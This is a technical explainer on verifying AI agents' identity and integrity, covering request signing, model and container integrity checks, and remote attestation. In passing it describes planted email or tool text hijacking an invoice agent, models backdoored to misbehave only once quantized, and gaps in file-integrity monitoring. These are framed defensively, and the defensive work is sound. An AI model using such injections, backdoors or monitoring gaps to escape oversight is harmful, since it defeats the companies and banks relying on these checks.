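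The IETF working group draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing automated web traffic. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its domain. The agent signs its requests and names that domain in a header. The website fetches the keys over HTTPS, verifies the signature with the matching key, and keeps a copy of the keys for later visits.

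A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the website should grant the request. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. Signatures still help a website recognise a returning visitor and limit or block it.

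A website can credit a request to the wrong sender if it looks up the key alone. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at their own address, and a shop stores it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but names OpenAI's address. If the shop doesn't check which address the key came from, it will credit the request to OpenAI. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the address and key as a pair.

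Web Bot Auth also requires much less of a signature than WIMSE does. The signature needs to cover only the host and the header naming the agent's domain, and its recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Anyone who observed such a request to read a shop's page could reuse the signature to submit an order to the same shop before it expired. Meunier and Major warn of this and recommend covering more. They don't require a digest of the body because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and agents would have to hold each body in memory to hash it. Companies that run agents can choose stricter signatures. OpenAI's browser agent Operator signs the method, path and host as well as the agent header, according to Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*.

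Adoption has begun but is uneven. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* named Vercel, Shopify and Visa among the companies that had implemented the protocol by October 2025. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of the agent's requests around 12 October 2026, without announcing it, but that few carry a signature so far. The standard is also late. An online explainer, *web-bot-auth*, gave 30 April 2026 as the date for submitting the specifications for approval, but Meunier and Major's September text was still a working draft.

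A website can't conclude much from a missing signature. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) says that some agents work through the user's own browser or phone and may look exactly like the customer.

A signed request usually identifies only the agent's operator. One operator may serve millions of people, and Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) observes that websites see the operator, not the person using the agent. If one user abuses a shop through a popular agent, the shop may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and blocking everyone who uses that agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a hashed user ID that lets a website act against a single account behind a shared agent.

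### Agent cards and model files

Publishers can also sign files that describe an agent or form part of it. An agent card is a short file listing an agent's name, provider, web address and skills. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together, uses these cards and lets publishers sign them. A valid signature proves that the publisher vouched for the description, but the description may be wrong. If the invoice agent's card lists paying approved suppliers as its only skill, the signature doesn't stop the agent from paying someone else.

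To sign a model, the publisher hashes its weights and signs the hash. For large models, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each layer separately, then repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until only one remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. Changing a single weight changes the final hash, and comparing the layer hashes shows which layer changed.

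A company that downloads a model can make this check before loading it. But the invoice agent's model runs on another firm's machines, so the company using the agent has no weights to hash. Sharif notes that Sigstore, an open-source signing system, covers stored model files but not a model's answers, and proposes that hosting firms sign each answer together with hashes of the weights and the question. The company could then detect whether a proxy had altered an answer, and would have a signed statement of which model the firm claims to have run. A dishonest firm could still run a cheaper model and attach the hash of the expensive one, so Sharif's scheme also includes hardware evidence. The proposal is a single-author draft that expired in October 2026.

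Compression creates another gap. Firms often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits, to make it cheaper to run. The original signature doesn't cover the new files this produces. Sharif cites research in which attackers built models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. The signature on the original model would still be valid. Sharif proposes that whoever quantizes the model sign a record of the rounding error in each layer, but this may not catch an attack that stays within normal rounding error.

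### Four hard cases

A thief who copies the invoice agent's private key and current token can sign new payment orders that pass the bank's first seven checks. The five-minute limit on signatures doesn't help, because the thief can make a fresh signature for every order. The theft ends when the token expires, provided the agent generates a new key for each token, as Campbell and colleagues recommend. They also note that shutting down an agent, or refusing it new tokens, does not cancel the tokens it already has. A key inside a security chip is much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to make the chip sign. The bank's stored requests prove only which key signed them, so the company can truthfully reply that it did not send the thief's orders.

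If three copies of the agent share one key and one of them starts paying the wrong account, the signatures don't show which copy is at fault, so the company may have to stop all three. Shared names, as in SPIRE, cause the same problem, and Sharif's framework requires a distinct identity for every running copy. A simpler arrangement would be to let the copies share a name but give each its own key. The bank could then record which key signed each payment, which should be enough to identify the faulty copy. The copies can have the same permissions because they do the same job.

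An old version of the software is a problem even if nobody has stolen anything. Suppose the publisher signs version 1 of the joining program in March and discovers a serious flaw in June. The March signature will still verify in December, because neither the file nor the key has changed. An attacker who can choose which version starts can bring the flaw back. Withdrawing the publisher's key would also invalidate every good version signed with it, so the company needs a current list of approved versions, or signatures that expire. Meunier and Major require dates on signed key lists for a similar reason, because an undated signature is "a permanent assertion". The bank can't detect the problem from the payment requests, which look the same from either version. The section on container integrity explains how to check the version when the agent starts.

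The last case is the hijacked agent that pays into a new account because of a planted email. The signature on the order is valid because the invoice agent did send it. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) objects that the web's new identity systems for agents show who is making a request but not whether to grant it. After the money has gone, the signature still helps investigators trace the payment to one agent and one minute.

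Loosemore proposes limiting the action itself, with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person responsible, a receipt and a way to undo the result. A second signature can help if someone other than the agent makes it. If an accountant had signed a permission to pay supplier 118 at its known account, the bank could refuse to pay any other account, even if the email had led the model to request it. This fails if the accountant approves the new account based only on the agent's request.

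## Container integrity before and after start

The bank can verify the signature on a payment order without learning anything about the program that produced it. The company running the invoice agent can find out more because it chose the image and can examine the container. Container integrity means that the host started the right image and that the running container still matches it. The company can check the image by comparing hashes at start-up, but the container can change at any time afterwards, and no single check detects every such change.

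### What an image digest identifies

A container image consists of layers, each a bundle of files. The invoice agent's image might have one layer with a small Linux system, another with Python and its libraries, and a third with the joining program. A short file called the manifest lists the hash of every layer and of a configuration file of default settings. The image digest *d* is the hash of the manifest. Changing one byte in a layer changes that layer's hash, which changes the manifest and therefore *d*.

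People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as "invoice-agent:latest", which the image registry, the server that stores the images, maps to a digest. Anyone with permission to publish can usually point the tag at a different image, so two machines that fetch "latest" an hour apart may run different software. The "latest" image isn't necessarily the newest version either, since "latest" is just the default when nobody specifies a tag. A company that wants to know what it is running has to refer to the image by its digest.

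The digest does not cover everything that happens at start-up. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) points out that the host also controls a container's environment variables, the commands it receives and the order in which its layers are mounted. Someone who controls the host could start the approved invoice agent with a setting that sends its payment requests to a different address, and the digest would still match.

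### From build to admission

At most companies, when a developer submits a change, a build server automatically fetches the source code, assembles the image and uploads it. An intruder on the build server can add malicious code before anyone computes the digest, so the company also needs evidence of where the image came from. Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and build process used to produce an image. It can show that the image came from the company's own repository and not from someone's laptop, but not that the source code was harmless.

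The simplest way to sign images is to keep a signing key on the build server, where an intruder can copy it. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, propose a separate signing service that uses each key only once:

1. The build server sends the service the image digest, the provenance record and a list of the image's software components. It authenticates with a token tied to a particular user.
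2. The service generates a new key pair and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that user.
3. It signs the digest and deletes the private key.
4. It submits the signature and certificate to a transparency log, a public record to which anyone can see additions but from which nobody can quietly remove an entry. The log returns a proof of inclusion, which lets others verify that the entry is there.
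5. The service stores the signature, certificate and proof next to the image.
6. Before the company's cluster (a group of machines that run containers under common management) starts the image, an admission check examines all three.

The admission check accepts an image only if four conditions hold. Here *s* is the signature, *C* the certificate, *pk*(*C*) and id(*C*) the public key and user named in it, and *A* the company's list of authorised signers.

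| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| Verify(*pk*(*C*), *d*, *s*) = true | The key in the certificate signed this exact digest |
| id(*C*) ∈ *A*, and *C* is valid | A trusted authority issued the certificate to someone who may release images |
| VerifyProof(*s*, *C*, *d*) = true | The log contains this signing event |
| *t*(start) ≤ *t*(log) ≤ *t*(end) | The log recorded the event while the certificate was valid |

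This design requires little trust in the image registry. An unsigned image uploaded by an attacker fails the first condition, and one signed under an unauthorised name fails the second. The admission check also detects an image altered on its way to the cluster, because it computes the digest of the image it received.

The cluster must trust the certificate authority to protect its key, and the signing service to identify users correctly and delete each private key. It also relies on outsiders to watch the log for tampering. Cosign, the Sigstore project's signing tool, generates its keys on the build server, and Fotiou and colleagues argue that a central service is easier to protect. That seems right, but an intruder in the central service could sign images in any developer's name. SPIRE's signing key carries a similar risk.

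An attacker who steals an authorised developer's token satisfies all four conditions. The log then helps the company discover the theft, because the forged release appears there under the developer's name. Suppose a monitoring program checks the log every *T*(mon) minutes, the company needs *r* minutes to block a bad image, and the cluster refuses any image whose log entry is less than *T*(acc) minutes old. The company can then stop the attack before a container starts if *T*(acc) ≥ *T*(mon) + *r*. With hourly monitoring and half an hour to respond, all new images, including urgent security fixes, would have to wait 90 minutes. To detect the forgery, the monitoring program must also compare the log with the company's own release records.

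Fotiou and colleagues built a prototype that works with the build systems of GitHub and GitLab, but they did not benchmark it. They argue, plausibly, that the overhead is "negligible" because the checks are ordinary signature verifications. The only delay they report is the roughly 12 minutes it takes for an entry to appear in Rekor, the public log they used. Many logs first return a promise to include an entry, and the cluster should wait for the proof of inclusion.

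### Old images and untrusted clusters

The four conditions do not solve the problem of old versions described in the previous section. The fourth condition compares only dates from the time of signing, so an image containing the flawed March version would still pass in December, although Fotiou and colleagues write that this condition prevents the replay of old signatures.

The remedy is again a list of what is currently approved, here image digests. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe such a list in *C8s*, a paper on their company's system for running containers on rented clusters. The company signs the list, and a program on each machine rejects any image whose digest is not on it. The list needs a version number or an expiry date, or an attacker could bring back an old list that approves an old image.

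Asad and colleagues put the check on each machine because the cloud provider often runs the control plane, the software that decides which containers start where. An admission check in the control plane does not protect against someone who controls that software. Wherever the check runs, it should replace any tag with the digest it approved, because the tag could otherwise point to a different image by the time the machine downloads it. SPIRE's check of the image hash, which Avirneni (2025) describes in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, adds another safeguard.

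### Files on disk

A running container normally has a writable scratch layer on top of the image's layers. When a program changes a file from the image, the system puts the changed copy in the scratch layer and leaves the original unchanged. Hashing the image again therefore would not detect that an intruder had replaced the joining program, because the digest would still match.

The simplest defence is to make the container's file system read-only, so that an intruder inside the container cannot replace the joining program on disk. This prevents changes but does not detect them, and it does little against an intruder who controls the host. Most programs also need somewhere to write, so the company usually adds a folder for temporary files, where an intruder can still write.

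A Linux feature called dm-verity detects changes to read-only data, including changes made from outside the container. It divides a disk into blocks and builds a tree of hashes over them. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, the disk has 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes each, or 128 megabytes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so one block holds 128 hashes. The lowest level of the tree therefore needs 256 blocks, the next needs two, and the top needs one. The root hash is the hash of the top block combined with a fixed random value.

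When a program reads a data block from the disk, the kernel hashes it and follows the hash tree up to the root hash. If any hash doesn't match, the read fails. The kernel can check a large disk one block at a time, but it won't notice a change in a block that nobody reads. The correct root hash must also come from a trusted source. An optional setting checks each data block only the first time it is read, which saves work but misses later changes to that block.

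Parma, which Microsoft uses for confidential containers on Azure, applies dm-verity to every image layer. A policy lists the approved root hashes and the commands that the host may send, and a program inside a hardware-protected virtual machine refuses any layer or command not on the list. Johnson and colleagues call this an "inductive proof" about the container's future, because if the initial state is approved and only approved actions can change it, every later state is approved too. Running in the protected machine slowed their test programs by 0 to 26%, while the policy itself added less than 1%.

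This proof covers the layers and commands that the policy controls, but not everything the program does once it is running. If a flaw in the joining program lets an attacker take control of it with a malicious invoice, the attacker doesn't need a new layer or a command from the host. Ferro, Bravi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation*, make the same objection to Parma and propose measuring files as the container uses them.

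### Files in use and unfamiliar programs

When a program opens or executes a file, the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) checks whether its policy covers that kind of access. If so, IMA hashes the file and adds the hash to a list. It also updates a register in a security chip, using the formula *R*(new) = H(*R*(old) ‖ *m*), where H is a hash function, *m* is the new measurement and ‖ means joining two values. Since nobody can set the register directly, an intruder who deletes an entry from the list can't make the register match again without restarting the machine. The section on remote attestation explains how an outsider obtains and checks these values.

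According to the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* page, measuring a file never blocks access to it. A separate function, appraisal, can block a file whose hash or signature is wrong. The page also mentions a built-in policy that skips the temporary file system that holds /tmp, because temporary files rarely have approved hashes. An intruder might well put a program there. IMA also avoids listing the same file twice, so switching back to an old version already on the list adds no new entry.

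Ordinary IMA keeps one list for the whole machine. Ferro and colleagues modified the kernel to give each container its own list, which lets a company detect programs that are absent from the image. The company raises an alarm when a program starts in the container and its hash is not in the approved set. This would catch an intruder who downloads and runs a tool for copying the company's invoices. However, the kernel deletes a container's list when the container closes, so an attacker could run a program undetected between the last check and the shutdown. Ferro and colleagues recommend saving the list when the container closes.

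Scripts are harder to catch, which matters for AI agents because many of them run code that a model has just written. When someone runs a script with Python, the kernel may record only that Python started, and Python is in the approved image. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* page describes a newer function that lets Python and similar interpreters check with the kernel whether they may run a file. A strict setting also makes them reject code passed as a command instead of a file. Interpreters have to support these checks, and the default setting enforces neither restriction.

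Measurement adds little overhead. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports no noticeable slowdown in a stress test that compiled the Linux kernel while IMA measured every file the job read or executed. In Ferro and colleagues' tests, the slowest step was obtaining a signed report from the security chip, which took over a second.

Integrity checks can raise false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting client software, cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected system updates made uncompromised machines fail checks based on Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as they are loaded. The same experiments found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. A company can reduce false alarms by updating its approved hashes whenever it updates the software, but then whoever controls the updates can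 also approve a malicious file.

### Changes in memory

These checks all concern files, but an attacker can also change a program after the kernel has loaded it into memory. Ferro and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. *PDRIMA* (2025), a paper on measuring software in ARM chips' secure areas, points out that IMA and its extensions also depend on a correct kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can stop it from recording new measurements.

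A kernel flaw called Copy Fail, disclosed in April 2026, shows how this can happen. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory to avoid rereading them from disk. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the flaw let ordinary users change four bytes at a time in the memory copy of any file they could read. An attacker could take over the machine by altering a program that runs with administrator rights. The file on disk never changed, so file integrity checks still passed. dm-verity would not have helped, since it checks data when Linux reads it from disk into memory.

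The flaw also crossed container boundaries, because containers on one host share these memory copies. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) warns that one compromised container could corrupt programs used by other containers and by the host. The invoice agent's image could be intact while a neighbouring container attacked the host. Patches have fixed Copy Fail, but it had been in the kernel since 2017, and other flaws of this kind may remain.

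Running the container in a trusted execution environment protects its memory from the host and from other workloads outside that environment. Asad and colleagues note that it doesn't protect against a bug in the program inside. To detect an attack that exists only in memory, a company has to monitor what the program does, for example through its system calls or its network connections, which the section on network behaviour discusses.

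### Three changes to the invoice agent

The checks work best for software that gets all its code from its image, but the invoice agent gets much of what determines its behaviour from elsewhere. Suppose the agent installs a Python library to read a supplier's invoice in an unusual format. Later, a tool server sends a new description of its supplier lookup tool, and the firm that hosts the agent's model switches to a newer model.

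| Event | Image digest and dm-verity | IMA | Alarm for programs absent from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installs a library | Still match | New entries, if the policy covers the folder and the way Python reads the files | Usually none, because Python loads the library itself |
| The tool server sends a new description | Still match | No entry if the text goes straight into memory | None |
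| The hosting firm replaces the model | Still match | No entry | None |

Of these changes, the checks could detect only the one to the library, which may be harmless. The new tool description could contain a planted instruction to send bank details to a stranger, and the new model could respond differently to every invoice. A company can compare the tool description with the agent manifest, but it needs the hosting firm's cooperation to learn which model is running. The section on when a changed agent is still the same agent covers both cases.

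The container checks are still useful because the joining program, which holds the keys and enforces the payment limit, comes entirely from the image. If an intruder replaces that program, none of the agent's other limits are reliable.

### Agents that change their own environment

Coding agents raise a more serious objection. They install packages and write and run programs, so their containers stop matching their images within minutes of starting. An alarm for every unfamiliar program would go off all day, and the company would soon ignore it. On this view, coding agents should not be held to the second claim of container integrity.

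The company can limit this drift with disposable sandboxes, starting a fresh container from the approved image for each task and destroying it afterwards. The container still drifts from its image, but the changes last only as long as the task. An intruder would have to break in again for each task, unless malicious code leaves the sandbox along with the agent's finished work. Destroying the container also destroys evidence, so the company should save the container's logs first.

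A sandbox also needs a strong boundary. An agent running unfamiliar code in an ordinary container could have used Copy Fail to take over the host. The CERT Coordination Center says virtual machines contain the damage, because each has its own kernel and the flaw gives no direct way out to the host. A small virtual machine for each task therefore seems better for coding agents.

The company can also separate the parts that should change from the rest. The IMA documentation gives an example in which signed, stable software is on a read-only file system that the kernel appraises, and files under test are on another that it does not. For a coding agent, the joining program and its settings would go on the appraised file system and the project files on the other. Servers commonly have a rule that a program may write to a folder or execute files from it, but not both. This rule would stop a coding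 agent from testing its own code. It is safer to run that code in a second container that has no keys. The company can then require an exact match for the container with the keys and allow drift in the other.

Approved package sources cover software that the agent downloads. The company runs its own package server with versions it has examined, records their hashes, and blocks downloads from anywhere else. An installed package then has a reference value even though it was not in the image. The protection depends on how carefully the company approves packages. A server that automatically copied new releases in August 2025 would have passed on the malicious versions of Nx. Waiting a few days before accepting new releases would probably have avoided them, but it also delays security fixes.

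The company still has no reference value for code that the agent has just written, because no approved version of that code exists yet. The company therefore has to test and review the code before it leaves the sandbox.

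## Remote attestation

The bank can't examine the invoice agent's container as the company can. It also can't rely on a list of hashes sent by the agent, because an intruder who had replaced the joining program could make the replacement send the approved list. In remote attestation, a part of the machine that the agent's software cannot alter records and signs the measurements. The bank can then check what the machine is running without relying on the software it is checking.

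### The roles and one exchange

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the IETF published as RFC 9334 in 2023. It defines roles and messages but no protocol, so two products can both follow it and still be incompatible.

| Role | Task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The rented machine that runs the agent |
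| Verifier | Compares the evidence with reference values and issues a result | A checking service that the bank trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide how to treat the attester | The bank |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The company, for its agent; the makers of the firmware and operating system, for theirs |

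The attester consists of a target environment, which is the software being measured, and an attesting environment, which collects and signs the measurements. The machine has to keep them apart, because software with access to the signing key could forge a good report about itself.

Suppose the agent asks to make a large payment and the bank wants to check the machine first. One exchange could go like this:

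1. The verifier generates a fresh nonce, and the bank passes it to the machine as a challenge.
2. The attesting environment measures the software, or looks up the measurements it has recorded since the machine started.
3. It signs the measurements and the nonce together with its attestation key. This is the evidence, which the machine sends to the bank and the bank forwards to the verifier.
4. The verifier uses the chip maker's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to genuine hardware. It then checks the signature and the nonce, and compares each measurement with its reference value.
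5. The verifier signs a result and returns it to the bank.
6. The bank checks the verifier's signature and applies its own policy. It might allow the payment, allow only small payments or refuse.

The verifier and the bank apply separate policies because the bank may need to refuse a machine even if it is in good condition. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that allows only its own laptops onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Software measurements also wouldn't reveal a stolen copy of the invoice agent on a rented machine of the same type, so the bank also needs a list of the company's machines or a key that the thief couldn't copy.

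The nonce prevents anyone from replaying old evidence, but it shows only that the signature is recent. A machine that last started in March can sign its March measurement today. Timestamps can replace nonces if the attester has a trustworthy clock, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many trusted execution environments have none. In a third method, a central service periodically sends everyone a new identifier, which the attester includes in its evidence. The verifier then does not have to remember a nonce for every check, but an attacker who can delay the identifiers can make old evidence look current.

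### How a TPM records what started

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that keeps measurements in registers and signs them on request. Software can only extend the registers used for measured start-up, by the same formula that the Integrity Measurement Architecture uses for files:

*R*(new) = H(*R*(old) ‖ *m*)

Suppose a register starts at zero. The firmware measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and extends the register with the measurement *m*₁ before starting it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, whose measurement is *m*₂:

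*R*₁ = H(0 ‖ *m*₁)

*R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ *m*₂)

A toy rule in place of the hash function shows the effect with small numbers. It multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. If the bootloader's measurement is 17 and the kernel's is 40, the register goes from 0 to 17 and then to 91. An altered bootloader with measurement 18 gives 18 and then 94, although the kernel hasn't changed. Measuring the original two programs in the opposite order gives 37. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order.

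Under the toy rule, the altered bootloader could still reach 91 by reporting 37 as the kernel's measurement. With a real hash function, finding a measurement that produces the approved value is infeasible.

An altered bootloader can report a false measurement of the kernel, but it can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. Each layer measures the next before running it, and the kernel can extend the chain by measuring the agent's files. Nothing measures the first piece of code. On many machines, this code is in memory that software cannot change, and the verifier relies on the manufacturer's assurance that it is sound. The TPM relies on the firmware, bootloader and kernel to send it measurements and doesn't examine any software itself.

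When a challenge arrives, the TPM signs the register values and the nonce, producing a report called a quote. The machine usually also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log. If they match the signed values, nobody has removed or changed an entry.

### What trusted execution environments add

A TPM helps the bank find out what software a machine started, but it doesn't protect that software from whoever controls the machine. An administrator at the cloud provider might be able to read the invoice agent's private key from memory while every register still had the approved value.

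AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX are processor features that encrypt a whole virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system cannot read it. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with Intel's older SGX, which protects a single process. Protecting a virtual machine is more convenient for an agent, because the joining program and its libraries can run largely unchanged. But the bank must then trust everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system.

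The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents when it starts, and the platform can later sign a report containing that measurement. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) says that AMD's firmware derives a signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version. On Intel's system, a separate protected program, the quoting enclave, holds the key. The initial measurement doesn't cover containers that start later, so each of them needs its own measurement or an approved policy like Parma's.

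The software inside the virtual machine can also add a short value of its choice to the report. In the section on signatures, the bank could not tell from a token how the agent stored its private key. To help with this, the agent can generate a key pair inside the protected virtual machine and put a hash of the public key in the report. The verifier then knows that software in a virtual machine with this measurement supplied that public key. The hardware signs the value without interpreting it, so the verifier still has to know that the measured software generates its keys properly and never exports them.

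### Passports and background checks

In the exchange above, the bank received the evidence and sent it to the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model because it resembles an employer contacting a job applicant's former employers. In the passport model, the agent's machine sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any number of relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport.

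If the invoice agent makes 300 payments in a morning, 300 background checks would burden the verifier and delay every payment. The bank would also see the evidence, which may reveal the machine's exact firmware and therefore its flaws. With a passport, the verifier receives the evidence once and the bank receives only the result. The verifier also gets no record of each time the company deals with the bank. But the bank won't learn of a later change to the agent until the passport expires.

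A thief might also copy the passport, so Voit and colleagues require the attesting environment to sign the result too. A copy is then useless without that environment's key. They also describe a way to combine the two models, in which the machine obtains a result from the verifier at regular intervals. When it contacts the bank, it signs this result together with a new nonce from the bank and a small amount of current evidence. The bank can check these without waiting for the verifier. This seems a good arrangement for the invoice agent's routine payments, with a full background check for unusually large ones.

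A certificate issued after a software check, as the AIMS draft allows, already works somewhat like a passport.

### The Entity Attestation Token

Chip makers have their own evidence formats, so a bank that read evidence directly might need different software for every kind of machine. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a standard format for such information. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., 2025) defines it as a signed set of claims, named pieces of information about a device or program. The paper's simplest example has five claims: a nonce, a serial number, the manufacturer, and the software's name and version. The nonce must contain at least 64 bits of randomness so that nobody can guess it.

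The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) format can carry both evidence and attestation results. An attester can send a token containing measurements, and the verifier can reply with another that reports only whether they passed. The standard makes no claim mandatory. Profiles written for particular industries or products list the claims they need, so knowing only that a token is an EAT tells a reader little about its contents.

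A valid token is little evidence of security by itself. Lundblade and colleagues note that some systems protect the signing key with a TPM and others with ordinary software, so a bank that receives a valid token has to find out which kind of key signed it. The bank can also grant partial trust, and Lundblade and colleagues give the example of allowing a payment only up to a limit.

### Graded results

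Voit and colleagues' draft, known as AR4SI, gives verifiers a common way to express such partial trust. A verifier can make up to eight claims about an attester:

| Claim | What the verifier has assessed |
|---|---|
| Instance identity | Whether it recognises this particular machine and knows of no compromise |
| Configuration | Whether the settings expose known vulnerabilities |
| Executables | Whether the programs and scripts in memory are approved |
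| File system | Whether chosen folders contain only approved files |
| Hardware | Whether the hardware and firmware are genuine and free of known flaws |
| Runtime opaque | Whether the memory is hidden from the host and from other programs |
| Storage opaque | Whether the machine encrypts its stored secrets |
| Sourced data | Whether data from other systems comes from attested sources |

The verifier gives each claim a number in one of four tiers. "Affirming" means the verifier supports the claim, "warning" means it has found a reason for caution, "contraindicated" means it considers the attester untrustworthy in this respect, and "none" means it makes no assertion. For executables, the value 2 means the machine has loaded only approved code during and after start-up, while 3 covers only start-up. Both are affirming. Unrecognised code in memory gets 33, a warning, and code the verifier rejects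 gets 96.

A bank can use the numbers to write one policy for many kinds of hardware, but not every kind can support every claim. Voit and colleagues say that a machine with only a TPM could hardly justify an affirming value for hidden memory, and that a relying party would be right to reject such a claim.

EAR, a second draft format, packages these claims in an EAT that the verifier signs. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) also defines an overall status, which can be no better than the worst individual claim. In its example, a device has genuine hardware and a recognised identity but has loaded unauthorised code, so its overall status is "contraindicated".

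A missing claim doesn't lower the overall status. In another of Fossati and colleagues' examples, a protected virtual machine has the overall status "affirming" although the verifier has confirmed only its identity. They explain that the platform's verifier may not have reference values for the software inside, in which case the relying party has to complete the check. A bank that looked only at the word "affirming" could accept an invoice agent whose code nobody had examined. Fossati and colleagues recommend against leaving out the individual claims.

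The sourced data claim fits AI agents awkwardly. Read literally, it calls for a warning when data comes from unattested sources, and the invoice agent reads email from suppliers whose machines nobody has attested. A strict verifier would therefore give every such agent a warning, however well the company ran it. The warning would be accurate, since planted text in an email is one of the main dangers to the agent, but it wouldn't help the bank tell one agent from another. A verifier could avoid the warning by making no claim about the data, but then the overall status wouldn't reflect the danger.

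### Tying evidence to a record of actions

These results describe a machine, but an investigator looking into a wrong payment usually starts with a record of what the agent did. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) links the results to such a record, an "action evidence package", which is a signed log of an agent's action, who authorised it and what happened. The agent's own software writes the log, so if someone had secretly swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, the log could be correctly signed and still be misleading.

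Sokolov's method hashes the recorded outcome together with a fresh nonce and has a TPM sign this value along with its registers. One of the registers contains a measurement that stands for the model. A later investigator can then check whether the outcome belongs with that state of the machine. Sokolov built a small version and tried four cases:

| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approved state and fresh nonce | Attested |
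| A different model measurement in the register | Contested: the signature is valid, but the register doesn't match |
| An old quote sent in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a valid quote | Rejected |

All four came out as intended, but Sokolov used a software TPM, a program that imitates the chip, on a single workstation. Anyone who controlled that workstation could probably have taken the signing key. The model measurement was a made-up value, the action record was synthetic, and a short set of checks replaced a full verifier. The verdicts also follow almost directly from how hashes and signatures work. The experiment was meant to show that RATS and action records can fit together, and it is good evidence of that, but it can't show how well the combination would resist an attacker. Sokolov acknowledges this and proposes a study with real hardware and a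 real model as the next step.

Even a real TPM would sign whatever outcome hash the software gave it. An intruder who took over the joining program in memory could submit a false outcome, and the verdict would still be "attested" as long as the registers hadn't changed. Running the model again would not show whether the outcome was genuine, because a model's output is often partly random. The company's TPM also cannot measure the invoice agent's model, which runs elsewhere.

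### Tying evidence to a connection

Evidence can be genuine and fresh but come from the wrong machine. Suppose an attacker runs an altered invoice agent and can also reach an untouched one. When the bank sends a nonce to the altered agent, the attacker forwards it to the untouched machine and returns that machine's evidence. The bank would then wrongly believe it had checked the agent it was connected to. The nonce doesn't prevent this relay attack because the evidence is new.

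The usual defence is to include in the evidence a value unique to one connection. The bank computes the value independently and rejects the evidence if the two don't match. In the draft *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, Mihalcea (2026) puts this binding first among the goals for the IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group, which is adding attestation to TLS. Mihalcea also says attestation should supplement ordinary authentication, not replace it.

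The group is considering two main designs. One sends the evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) describes the January 2026 version of this design. The agent and the bank would first agree on a type of evidence. Each side would then compute a value called the binder from the handshake's secrets, its messages and the agent's public key. The agent would prove that it held the matching private key, and its trusted execution environment would sign evidence containing the binder. The bank would have this evidence checked before it accepted any payment orders.

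Sheffer and colleagues argue that building attestation into TLS keeps the security work in widely shared TLS software, so developers don't have to change their applications. Both sides also know each other's identity and state as soon as the connection opens.

The other design completes an ordinary handshake first and then sends the evidence over the open connection. It uses exported authenticators, an existing way for one side of a TLS connection to present a further certificate and prove that it belongs to that connection. The application has to hold back sensitive data until the check succeeds, which gives developers more chances to make mistakes. But the bank can ask for new evidence at any time without reconnecting. Mihalcea's use cases include an agent that keeps a connection open and has to present fresh evidence before it starts a payment.

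Sardar and colleagues favour attestation after the handshake. They argue that most uses need repeated checks anyway, so a separate check during the handshake adds complexity for little benefit. Using formal analysis, a computer-assisted mathematical examination of the protocols, they found a weakness in how several deployed designs for attestation during the handshake bind evidence to the connection. They report that the handshake proposal has since been extended to allow attesting again later. For agents that keep connections open for hours, attestation after the handshake seems the better choice, though short connections have less need of repeated checks.

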